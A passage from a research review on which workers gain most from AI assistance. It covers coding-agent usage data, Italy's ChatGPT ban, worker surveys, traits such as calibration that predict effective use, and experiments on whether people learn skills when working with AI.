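An analysis of 77,024 messages suggests one reason some workers gain more from AI assistance. For each additional 6.6 years of experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask the agent for a plan before any code and 0.8 points less likely to ask it to explain code. Developers who asked for a plan first also accepted more of the agent's code, perhaps because it was closer to what they wanted.

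However, a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that someone gained. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers, but few people would infer that designers are better at programming with AI. They may have asked for simpler things or checked the result less carefully. Experienced developers may accept more code because they write better requests, check the code faster, or work on projects they know well.

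Sarkar also compared 24 organizations that were already using Cursor with eight that were not. After the agent became the default, weekly merges, in which finished code joins a project, rose by 39% relative to the comparison group, and developers did not reverse significantly more of them. This comparison is better evidence that the agent raised output, but the data are for whole organizations, so they don't separate the output of senior and junior staff. Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, welcomed the findings but warned that no single measure captures AI's economic effect on software engineering, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025).

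### AI-written code on GitHub

Daniotti et al. (2026, *Science*) estimated each developer's AI use from their code. They trained a classifier to tell human-written Python code from AI-written code. The human examples came mainly from 2018, before AI could write useful programs. To make the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human-written function in English and a second model write a new function from the description.

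They then applied the classifier to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers on GitHub, where programmers share code. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of Python functions by US developers. People who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

Daniotti et al. estimated the effect on output by comparing each US developer's work across quarters. An increase in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits overall and 6.2% more among senior developers, with no statistically significant change among early-career developers. Developers who used more AI also tried more new combinations of software libraries (packages of ready-made code), and this increase was almost entirely among senior developers. Daniotti et al. suggest that senior developers understand AI code faster and spot its mistakes sooner.

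Beginners used AI more but appeared to gain less, so heavier use is not a reliable sign of greater benefit. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) reasoned in an earlier version of *Who is using AI to code?* that heavier use among beginners would, other things equal, narrow productivity gaps. The published version's separate estimates by experience suggest the opposite.

Comparing people with themselves removes fixed differences such as talent, but not changes in their work over time. A developer who starts a new project may both use more AI and commit more code that quarter, without one causing the other. The classifier also makes mistakes, which Daniotti et al. say lower their estimates. If it mistakes beginners' code for AI code more often than it does other developers' code, the estimate for beginners will be lowered the most. And, as in the Argentine experiment, a statistically significant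 gain in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ.

Commits are also an early stage of production. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimates that autocomplete raised commits by 40%, and that adding interactive agents and then autonomous agents brought the total increase to 140% and then 180%. But the 180% rise in commits led to only a 50% rise in the number of projects, partly because people still have to review and finish the code. If senior and junior developers differ in how well they finish projects, comparing their commits may be a misleading way to judge who gains more.

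### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and lifted the ban late that month. Because Italian programmers had not chosen to stop using it, comparing them with programmers elsewhere should come closer to showing cause and effect. Two teams made this comparison and reached opposite conclusions about beginners.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before and the four after Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Less experienced Italian users became about 10% more likely to produce any output on each of the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose. The effect then shrank. Experienced users' output did not change systematically, although they did slightly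 less debugging and other routine work.

Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT had been holding beginners back by giving them faulty answers that they could not recognize or quickly fix. They cite a study by Kabir and colleagues (2024), in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the four weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban. They combined commits, new projects and pull requests into one measure of output, which fell by 6.4% in Italy. Among the quarter of developers who had joined GitHub most recently, output fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. Output did not change significantly among the rest.

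Bonabi and colleagues argue that a window of a few days is too short for software work, which goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. Their results suggest that this isn't the full explanation, because output in their data was already about 8% lower in the first week of the ban, and an analysis of that week alone gave results similar to the main ones. Kreitmeir and Raschky also recorded only whether a person did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each person did. The teams used different comparison countries and disagree about whether Italians could have switched to rival chatbots such as Google's Bard.

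If Bonabi and colleagues are right, beginners depended on ChatGPT the most, but that doesn't necessarily mean they gained the most. People who have built their routine around a tool may do worse when they lose it than if they had never used it. More experienced people also benefited in other ways. When access returned, developers in the middle half by time on GitHub reviewed and discussed other people's work 22% more than before the ban.

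In the records from Anthropic, Cursor and GitHub, people who know more do better when they program with AI. Knowing more means a better grasp of the task in the Anthropic records, more years of work in the Cursor records and more years on the site in the GitHub records. All three findings are correlations. When Italy blocked ChatGPT, developers' access changed for a reason outside their control, but the evidence on how this affected beginners conflicts. That evidence also concerns the ChatGPT of early 2023, which made far more mistakes than current models.

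### Who reports saving time

Surveys cover the many occupations that coding records leave out. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) analyzed a summer 2026 Northeastern University survey of 38,375 US adults, including 20,275 workers.

Most workers (55%) did not use AI regularly for their job. A third used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of the hours saved. When Lazer and colleagues valued each hour by household income, the 10% of workers whose saved time was worth most accounted for 68% of the total value. This method raises the share of workers from richer households even if they save no more hours than others.

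In the survey, 59% of workers with a graduate degree said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of high-school graduates. Most of this gap reflects whether people use AI. Among workers with a graduate degree, 74% used it at least monthly, compared with 30% of high-school graduates. About 80% of the users with graduate degrees (59 ÷ 74) and 67% of the users with high-school diplomas (20 ÷ 30) saved at least an hour a week. If high-school graduates used AI as commonly as people with graduate degrees, and the same 67% of users saved that much time, about 49% of all high-school graduates would save it instead of 20%.

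High-school graduates might not close the gap by signing up, because many of them do work that AI can't help much with. Three quarters of workers in information and technology reported saving time, compared with 26% in health care and social assistance and 20% in hospitality and service jobs. Some of the concentration in the headline figure comes from differences between jobs, and is weak evidence of differences among people who do the same work.

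Men were more likely than women to save time (38% versus 27%), and people aged 25 to 44 were more likely to than younger or older workers. Among AI users, 83% of those whose employer had formally trained them saved time, compared with 67% of those without such training. However, employers may train the people who would have used AI most anyway.

Lazer and colleagues weighted the answers to match the US population, but the respondents came from online panels, not a random sample. All the hours are workers' own estimates, and the developers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI was making them faster. Overestimates by enthusiastic users would make the time savings look more concentrated than they are.

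The polling company Gallup found a similar pattern. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that employees who use AI describe gains in speed and creativity, but that users are also more likely to hold good jobs. The good jobs may have come first, so the finding can't show that AI improved anyone's position.

Use is also uneven among people who have the same tool. Over four weeks, the most active 10% of Cursor's users accounted for nearly two thirds of the tokens, the units in which AI models process text, according to Cursor's *Insights Lab*. In the most active group, 87% had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25% of those between the median and the top tenth. Heavy use costs money and isn't itself a gain, but people who run several agents at once are clearly working differently from most other users.

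### Differences within the same occupation

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, come closer to comparing workers who do similar work. In four waves of a national US survey between August 2025 and May 2026, they asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they regularly did and which of those they used generative AI for. Adoption was highest in management and professional jobs and in tasks such as data analysis and writing. But in most occupations, and for most tasks, fewer than half of the workers used it. Many people who did very similar work therefore differed in whether they used AI for it.

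Scores of how well AI could technically do each job explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, depending on the score used. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, possibly because of weaker technical skills or rules about private data. Workers in jobs with a lot of autonomy tended to use it more than predicted.

Bick and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about classifying people's work from chats. They compared their survey with task classifications of chats with Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. Classifiers have the text of a chat but usually not the person's job. For example, more than 15% of ChatGPT chats were classified as editing written documents, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task. Anthropic tried to infer the occupations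 of Claude Code users, which may reduce this problem, but it had to rely on the same transcripts.

### Adoption and pay in Denmark

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are especially likely to affect, including software developers, teachers, accountants and office clerks, and could check their answers against official pay records. Imas reports that in the first survey, in late 2023, women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to use ChatGPT for work. People who adopted ChatGPT had earned more than those who didn't since before it existed, but adoption was 0.6 percentage points less likely with each extra year of experience.

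The second survey, in late 2024, had about 25,000 respondents. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked the answers to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. This held even for people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains.

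One reason may be that workers didn't turn the saved time into shorter hours or extra pay. About 85% of users said they spent it on other tasks in the same job. Adopters were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, typically to one that pays better and where chatbots are more useful. Earnings for those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers, but too few switched to raise the average. People often change occupation to earn more even without AI, so chatbots may not have caused the faster growth.

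The Danish results end in December 2024, before most people had access to capable agents. They show that large reported gains do not always lead to higher pay, at least at first, so the hours in the Northeastern survey are a poor guide to wage gaps.

### The adoption margin

Imas and Shukla use evidence of this kind to explain why the workers who gain most from AI seem to differ between experiments and everyday work. Experiments largely remove differences in whether people adopt the tool, so the weakest workers gain most because they have the most room to improve. At work, people have to find the time, get permission, learn the tool and decide what to use it for. Those with higher pay, better education or more supportive managers are more likely to do so, and they gain more as a result.

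Support from employers seems to matter a great deal. In Danish workplaces that neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40% of workers had used one for work and 7% did so daily. Where employers did all three, the figures were 93% and 28%. Imas and Shukla cite a study by Chen and Stratton (2026) of 100,000 engineers at 500 firms, in which only about half had begun using AI coding tools 18 months after their firm bought licenses. When Microsoft gave an AI assistant to one of its divisions, use rose and then collapsed because staff had no protected time to learn it. Use recovered only after managers changed their approach.

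Attitudes can keep people from using a tool they already have. Among 595 business students in Norway, men were 25% more likely than women to be heavy AI users. The difference disappeared once researchers accounted for how the students saw AI, including whether they thought using it was cheating.

Imas and Shukla expect one of two outcomes, neither of which they consider inevitable. If prices fall and employers invest in training, adoption will broaden and weaker workers will catch up. If not, early adopters will build on their lead.

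The argument explains the Northeastern figures on education well, but two of the experiments that Imas and Shukla rely on don't fit it as well. They say the weaker business owners in Kenya did worse because they asked the AI about harder problems, an explanation that Otis and colleagues dropped from later versions of their paper. They also describe the Copilot trials by Cui and colleagues as experiments with an assigned task. In fact developers did their ordinary work and were free to ignore the offer of Copilot, as many did. Even with that freedom, newer developers took it up more often than senior ones and seemed to gain more from it.

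Adoption can't explain the GitHub results either if it means only whether and how much people use AI, because beginners used it most and had no detectable gain. Imas and Shukla can still account for this because their definition of the adoption margin includes how well people use AI. But the theory then nearly reduces to the claim that people who use AI better gain more from it. It still doesn't explain what using AI well consists of or why some workers do it better than others.

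### Whether agents reward different skills

A rival explanation is that the tools changed. An assistant that suggests the next line or reply gives weak workers something they couldn't have written, and they only have to judge whether it looks right. Someone using an agent has to set a clear goal at the start and evaluate far more output at the end. Both are easier for people who understand the problem, so agents should help experienced workers more, even though assistants helped beginners more.

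Sarkar's data fit this best, because both tools were part of the same product. Less experienced developers accepted more autocomplete suggestions, and more experienced ones accepted more of the agent's code. If access, training or enthusiasm alone made the difference, the same developers should have done better with both tools. Acceptance is an imperfect measure, but measurement error alone could produce this reversal only if it ran in opposite directions for the two tools.

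Studies of how people work with agents also support the idea. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), researchers watched developers with at least three years' experience as they worked, and surveyed 99 of them. These developers planned the work, supervised the agents closely, gave them only a few tasks at a time and kept complex tasks for themselves, though that last habit may have changed as agents have improved.

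Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, used records from the AI company Perplexity to compare sessions that began with nearly identical requests. Perplexity's agent worked for 26 minutes per session without help, compared with 33 seconds for its search tool. Agent users then spent more of their follow-up messages checking and extending the result. That would shift the advantage toward people who can tell whether the work is right, but the study compared the tools, not stronger and weaker users.

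However, experienced people sometimes gained more before agents were common. The GitHub data end in 2024, when most AI code still came from autocomplete and chatbots, and the WhatsApp assistant in Kenya could only give advice. Senior engineers also seemed to gain more in the small Google trial. Agents therefore can't be the only reason stronger workers gain more, though they may make this pattern more common.

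Agents also narrow some gaps. Cursor's agent let designers program, and Claude Code users who worked outside software did nearly as well as those who worked in it. Users' results differ according to how well they understand the problem, as Benzell and Myers's model would predict. The support tool at the company Brynjolfsson studied narrowed the gap because it supplied part of that understanding, suggesting the diagnosis as well as the wording. On this view, how much of the thinking a tool leaves to the worker is the more basic difference, and whether the tool is an assistant or an agent is a rough guide to it.

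Across the whole workforce, much of the difference in gains comes from whether people use AI at all, and employers can change that. Among people who already use it for the same kind of work, knowledge of the task probably matters more. In the Danish workplaces that offered encouragement, tools and training together, nearly everyone had tried a chatbot, but only 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day.

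## Which traits predict effective use

Two people who do a task equally well alone can gain different amounts from the same AI. To find out why, several research teams have tested whether traits such as grades, self-knowledge or personality predict how well people work with AI. The best-supported predictor so far is calibration, or how accurately people judge their own ability.

### Knowing your own ability

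In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) showed 732 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. Everyone pictured was either 16 to 19 or 23 to 26, so the task was hard, and participants without AI got about 65% right. A randomly chosen two thirds of participants saw an AI's estimate beside half of the photographs. The AI, a 2018 image-recognition model rather than generative AI, was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. The researchers told participants that it was better than the average person but worse than the best.

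The researchers measured each person's traits on the photographs that came without AI. Ability was the share of correct answers, counting any estimate above 50% as "over 21". Confidence was the probability a person gave to their own answer, so someone who said 20% was 80% confident that the person was under 21. Calibration compares the two averages:

calibration = −|average confidence − share of answers correct|

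The calibration score is accuracy minus average confidence, so a perfectly calibrated person scores 0, and someone who is 80% confident on average but right 65% of the time scores −15 percentage points. About 80% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points on average. At a given level of calibration, people one standard deviation higher in ability gained 2.2 points less. At a given level of ability, people one standard deviation better calibrated gained 1.4 points more. Combining these estimates gives the following gains:

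| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker at the task | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| Stronger at the task | 2.7 | 5.4 |

*Gains in percentage points for people one standard deviation below or above the average on each trait.*

People who are weak at a task and know it gain most because they have the most room to improve and are willing to take advice. Suppose an AI is right on 75 of 100 photographs, and Ana and Ben are each right on 60. If their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, each disagrees with the AI on 45 photographs, and the AI is right on 30 of those. Ana knows she is right only about 60% of the time, so she follows the AI whenever they disagree and gets 75 right. Ben thinks he is right 85% of the time, so he overrides the AI and still gets 60.

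Underconfidence can also hurt performance. Clara is right on 85 photographs but believes she is right on only 70. If she defers to the AI, her score falls to 75.

Caplin and colleagues looked for both mistakes by separating the photographs the AI got right, about three quarters of the total, from those it got wrong. Seeing the AI's estimate raised accuracy by 13.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 17.4 points when it was wrong. Overconfident people gained less from right estimates, and less confident people seemed to lose more from wrong ones, though the second difference could be due to chance. Overall, 68% of the people with AI did worse than they would have by copying its answer every time.

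### How much calibration could narrow the gap

Caplin and colleagues then estimated how far better calibration could reduce inequality. They used their equation to predict everyone's accuracy and measured the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The gap was 5.84 points without AI and 3.86 with it, a reduction of 34%. If everyone were perfectly calibrated, the gap with AI would be 2.30 points, 61% smaller than the 5.84-point gap without AI. People who were worse at guessing ages tended to be less well calibrated, so many of those with the most to gain were ignoring good advice. Without AI, perfect calibration would hardly change the gap (5.80 points), because knowing how well you guess ages doesn't improve your guesses.

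The 61% is a prediction, since the researchers did not change anyone's calibration. It assumes that a poorly calibrated person who learned to judge their own ability would gain as much as an equally able person who already could. If well-calibrated people are also more careful, for example, training would achieve less than predicted.

Martin, a co-author of the study, tested the same idea on the 227 radiologists described in the first section. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 percentage points more from AI (p = 0.026). That difference is large relative to AI's average effect, which was to raise accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. Accounting for calibration also made it clearer that less accurate radiologists tended to gain more.

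The radiologist result is less certain than the one for faces. It just missed statistical significance when Martin gave every radiologist equal weight (p = 0.054), and it was clearly not significant when he compared confidence with accuracy at each of ten confidence levels (p = 0.24). This finer measure matters because someone who is 75% sure of every answer and right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average, but their confidence doesn't help them decide which answers to hand over to the AI. In the face study, though, calibration still predicted gains when the researchers measured it differently.

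An experiment in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) comes closer to showing that calibration itself improves results. The researchers helped some participants match their confidence to their accuracy, then gave everyone advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who got help with calibration were more likely to side with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. Their final answers were more accurate than both their first answers and the AI's. The other participants' final answers were no more accurate than the AI's.

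Using AI may also make people worse at judging their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people scored about three points higher with AI but overestimated their scores by about four. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) cites an evaluation of agents in which less skilled workers' trust in the agents rose more after use. People who judge themselves well without AI may therefore judge themselves badly after months of using it.

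### Skill at using AI

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, argue that effective use depends on "AI interaction competence", the ability to draw useful answers out of an AI, filter and verify them, and refine the request. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to teach themselves how large language models work by studying at least three hours a day for three days. Some students, chosen at random, could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the others could use anything except language models.

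On the final exam, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%. Students with higher grade averages did not gain more from ChatGPT (p = 0.59), and neither did those who had done better on an entry exam (p = 0.2). Students with higher interaction competence did gain more (p < 0.05), while those with low competence gained little or did worse. Beginners benefited most if their competence was high, but much less if it was low.

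However, the paper is inconsistent about how it measured competence. Its description of the survey students took beforehand says they rated their own competence. The results section says they did not, and that the researchers inferred it from behavior, without specifying which behavior or what scale.

A good measure of competence has to be separate from the outcome. If students rated themselves, the finding is that those who thought they were good with ChatGPT learned more from it. If the researchers judged competence from the study sessions, the score may simply reflect how well the studying went. The comparison also required scores for students who could not use language models, and their sessions could not have provided them. Anand and Idan describe competence as something students had at the start, which would avoid the problem, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

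The choice of subject adds to the doubt, because students who know how to question a language model probably also know something about how such models work, which is what the exam tested. The result might be weaker for a subject such as tax law. With fewer than 200 students, the experiment also can't rule out that grades or prior knowledge had a modest effect. The groups became harder to compare because 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and only nine dropped out of the group with it.

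### A map that helped beginners

Anand and Idan also tested three ways of helping beginners, whom they defined as students who got fewer than eight of the 15 entry questions right. Some beginners using ChatGPT got a conceptual map, which listed the essential topics and a recommended order for studying them. Others had to study for an extra hour a day, and still others could study together.

| Beginners using ChatGPT | Average score | Standard deviation |
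|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 38% | 22 points |
| Conceptual map | 45% | 14 points |
| Extra hour a day | 37% | 22 points |

The map seems to have raised the lowest scores without lowering the highest. A student one standard deviation below the average scored about 16% without the map and 31% with it, while a student one standard deviation above scored about 60% either way. Students with low interaction competence appeared to benefit most, plausibly because beginners don't know what to ask and the map supplied the questions.

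Both the gain in the average and the extra benefit for less competent students were only weakly significant, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10. The groups were small, probably no more than about two dozen students each. The experiment also had no group with the map but without ChatGPT, so the map may be a good study aid even without ChatGPT. The map is cheap, so it is worth testing on more people.

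### Expertise and general ability

Prior knowledge had no detectable effect on the gains in Anand and Idan's experiment, but it seems to matter more in creative work. In one study, 50 professional artists and a matched group of laypeople used the same text-to-image AI to copy pictures and invent new ones. The artists produced more accurate copies and more varied ideas, even though they couldn't draw by hand. On its own, OpenAI's GPT-4o copied about as well as the artists and did slightly better than their average on the creative task, but it never beat the best human participants.

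The artists' advantage shows that expertise can carry over to a new tool, but not that expertise increased the gain from AI, since artists would presumably also have done better with pencils. The evidence that understanding the problem leads to more success in coding sessions has the same weakness.

General ability is an even weaker predictor of who gains. In the face study, Caplin and colleagues gave participants a short visual reasoning test. People with higher scores seemed to gain slightly less from AI, but this effect disappeared after the researchers corrected for measurement error in ability and calibration. Anand and Idan found no sign that students with better grades gained more.

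### Working out what the AI knows

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tested whether working well with AI is a separate ability. They reanalyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. Alone, people got 55.5% right. Working with GPT-4o, which got 71% right by itself, raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. Working with Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which got only 39% right, raised it by 16. (Riedl and Weidmann put these gains at 29 and 23 points in 2025 and have since revised them.)

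In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of a correct answer rises with a person's ability and falls with the question's difficulty. The model was much better at predicting answers left out of the fitting when it gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI, instead of a single ability. The two abilities correlated at 0.34, or at 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone and whose solo ability the researchers could therefore measure best. People who are good alone are usually good with AI too, but the two rankings differ.

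In this study, working with AI roughly halved the advantage of being good at answering the questions without it. The part of collaborative ability unrelated to solo ability was more valuable on questions where the AI was stronger. These results fit Benzell and Myers's model of a job with two tasks.

Riedl and Weidmann say that AI compressed the gap between people by 59%, measured by variance, which is based on squared distances from the average. The standard deviation fell by only about 35%, close to the 34% reduction in the face study.

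The researchers tried to explain collaborative ability using theory of mind, the capacity to work out what someone else knows and wants. In human teams, it is one of the best predictors of how well a person works with others. Language models rated each person's messages for signs that the writer had considered what the AI knew and could do. People with higher ratings tended to give better answers when they used AI, but there was no clear link when they worked alone. People also got better replies from the AI on questions where their rating was higher than usual, which a fixed trait such as experience with AI can't explain.

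The connection with theory of mind is tentative. The theory of mind ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability that solo skill doesn't explain. The ratings were also based on the messages that produced the AI's replies, and a clear request may get a good reply whether or not its writer thought about what the AI knew. Riedl and Weidmann controlled for the length, readability and spelling of the messages, and they rated each person's general tendency from their other conversations. But they acknowledge that another trait, such as skill at writing prompts, could explain the result. Current models would probably answer most of these questions correctly by themselves, leaving less for collaboration to add.

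### Instructing an agent to negotiate

Clear communication matters even more when an agent acts for someone without checking back. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, asked people to write instructions for AI agents that haggled over a used Toyota with other people's agents. The seller could sell elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so the two sides had up to $4,000 to split. A sale at $19,000 gave the buyer $3,000 and the seller $1,000. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles, could rehearse as often as they liked, and earned more if their agents got better deals.

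When AI agents negotiated for people, the results varied at least as much as when people haggled for themselves. The personal characteristics of the people instructing the agents explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about these people. The text of the instructions explained about 63%. Better AI models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency".

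The wide spread does not by itself show that AI amplifies existing skill, because the people who write the best instructions may not be the best negotiators. *Agentic Interactions* reports that gender and personality sometimes had the opposite effect on results when agents negotiated instead of people, which suggests that some people who do well in person lose their advantage. Unlike in most work, one person's gain in a negotiation is another's loss, so better instructions for everyone would not make everyone richer.

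### Teamwork and personality

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) studied people who worked with an AI agent in real time. In October 2024, they randomly paired 2,234 US participants with either another person or a GPT-4o agent that could chat, edit text and choose images. Participants did not know beforehand which kind of partner they had. Each pair had 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report. People with an AI partner produced 50% more ads each, with better text but worse images.

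With an AI partner, people who kept their messages on task made better ads, while those who chatted more socially made worse ones. People who delegated more got better text but not better images, and their ads were more alike. Those who guessed that their partner was an AI delegated more and stayed more on task. But people chose how to behave, so these patterns may reflect other differences between them. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much any kind of person gained from having AI.

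In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (2025), Ju and Aral looked more closely at the 1,258 people who had AI partners. A ten-question survey had measured their Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers had also randomly instructed each AI agent to behave as if it were high or low in each trait.

The three largest effects of pairing were all harmful. Ad quality was 0.39 standard deviations lower when extraverted people worked with a conscientious agent, 0.29 lower for conscientious people with an agreeable agent, and 0.26 lower for neurotic people with a conscientious agent. In these pairings, the agent pushed back slightly less on what the person wanted, which may be why quality fell. Some other pairings improved the text or images, but the evidence that a bad match hurts is stronger than the evidence that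 a good one helps. The researchers randomized only the agent's personality, so they can't say that being extraverted causes people to work worse with AI.

Other teams also need to confirm the findings. MIT Sloan reports that Aral and Ju have founded a company, Pairium AI, to match people with different types of AI, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

### Which traits have the strongest support

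The table ranks the traits by how strong the evidence is that they help people gain from AI beyond what their baseline performance predicts.

| Trait | Main evidence | Main weakness | Does training it improve work with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Calibration | Face study; radiologists; experiment that improved calibration | Weaker among radiologists on a finer measure | Yes, in one experiment |
| 2. Domain knowledge | Coding sessions; IG Group employees; artists | Usually no comparison with the same people unaided | Plausible, but slow to acquire |
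| 3. Communication | Conversations with AI; instructions to negotiating agents | Ratings often come from the messages that produced the result | Slightly on some tasks |
| 4. Verification skill | Part of AI interaction competence | Not measured separately | Untested in these studies |
| 5. Personality | One experiment on pairings | No comparison with unaided work | Untested; changing the AI may be easier |
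| 6. General ability | Puzzle test; grade averages | Little sign that it raises gains | Untested |

Domain knowledge ranks above communication because it predicts success in several unrelated kinds of work. But in many experiments with assigned tasks, people who knew less gained more, so knowledge probably helps most when the AI leaves important decisions to the user.

Verification ranks low because the evidence on it is thin, not because it is unimportant. Trusting AI works well only while it is usually right, but being able to spot its wrong answers should help whatever its error rate. Riedl and Weidmann found signs of this in data on 1,621 people who received AI advice but did not converse with the AI. People differed nearly as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their own judgment, and those with AI advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Researchers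 who test only an accurate AI can therefore mistake trust for skill.

Much of the evidence on calibration comes from overlapping research teams. Martin worked on both the face study and the radiologist study, and Weidmann co-authored both the face study and the research on theory of mind. The claims about interaction competence, machine fluency and personality pairing each depend on a single experiment.

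### What training can change

The evidence that training works is also strongest for calibration. Caplin and colleagues cite four studies in which training improved it, one with sessions of less than an hour. In *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), a press release from INFORMS, which publishes the journal version of the face study, Martin suggests that combining such training with AI could greatly increase the gains. But nobody in the face study received any training. One of the four studies, by Haddara and Rahnev (2022), found that feedback reduced people's bias but did not change their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Training may therefore help workers decide how much to trust themselves overall without showing them which answers to doubt.

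Evidence that communication training helps is weaker. Some Boston consultants received an overview of prompting, but it helped only slightly, and only on some tasks. A person's theory-of-mind rating varies from one question to the next, so people may be able to improve, but Riedl and Weidmann did not try to train anyone in the skill.

Anand and Idan recommend that companies train staff in interaction competence and say that sessions of 60 to 90 minutes can raise the performance of the weakest workers. Their experiment included no such sessions. Their beginners benefited most from the conceptual map, which showed them what they needed to learn but did not cover how to use AI.

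## What workers can do once the AI is taken away

When a beginner does better work with AI, the beginner may have learned something or may only be passing on what the AI produced. The difference matters mainly when the AI is unavailable or wrong, because people who could not have produced an answer themselves are less able to check the AI's. To find out whether people have learned, researchers test them without the AI.

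The results so far are mixed. Support workers who followed the AI's suggestions closely were faster even when the tool was down, but much of the education gap in the Argentine experiment came back once people answered questions alone. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites two other experiments in which the gains did not carry over to work without AI. Wu and colleagues found that people wrote better emails and performance reviews with AI but did no better on the next task without it. Wiles and colleagues found that consultants with no technical training could do data science tasks with AI but not after it was taken away.

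### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 developers who had used Python for at least a year but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write the complete answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

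In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67% (p = 0.01). The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The quiz gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. The researchers, Shen and Tamkin, think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, against one) and had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong.

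They watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Left all the code to the AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
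| Began with questions, then left the code to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Asked the AI again and again to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as the developers who had no AI. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33%, so half of the AI users account for the whole loss.

These groups are tiny, though, and people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood this kind of programming could ask better questions and would also do better on the quiz. Anthropic draws no causal conclusion from the patterns. The recordings do suggest that people learn from effort when it goes into understanding the code. Those who kept returning to the AI for fixes took the longest and learned the least, and those who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

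Developers without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Only four participants had less than four years' experience, so the trial can't show whether beginners lose more than others. It also covers only one library, one hour and a quiz taken right afterward.

### Two tutors in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, which randomized the kind of help that nearly 1,000 students in a Turkish high school got in the fall of 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic, the students practiced on set problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without notes or AI. Both the practice and the exam counted toward their grades.

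The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups for the practice period. The first had only their books, the second had a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4, and the third had a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. The tutor's prompt included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

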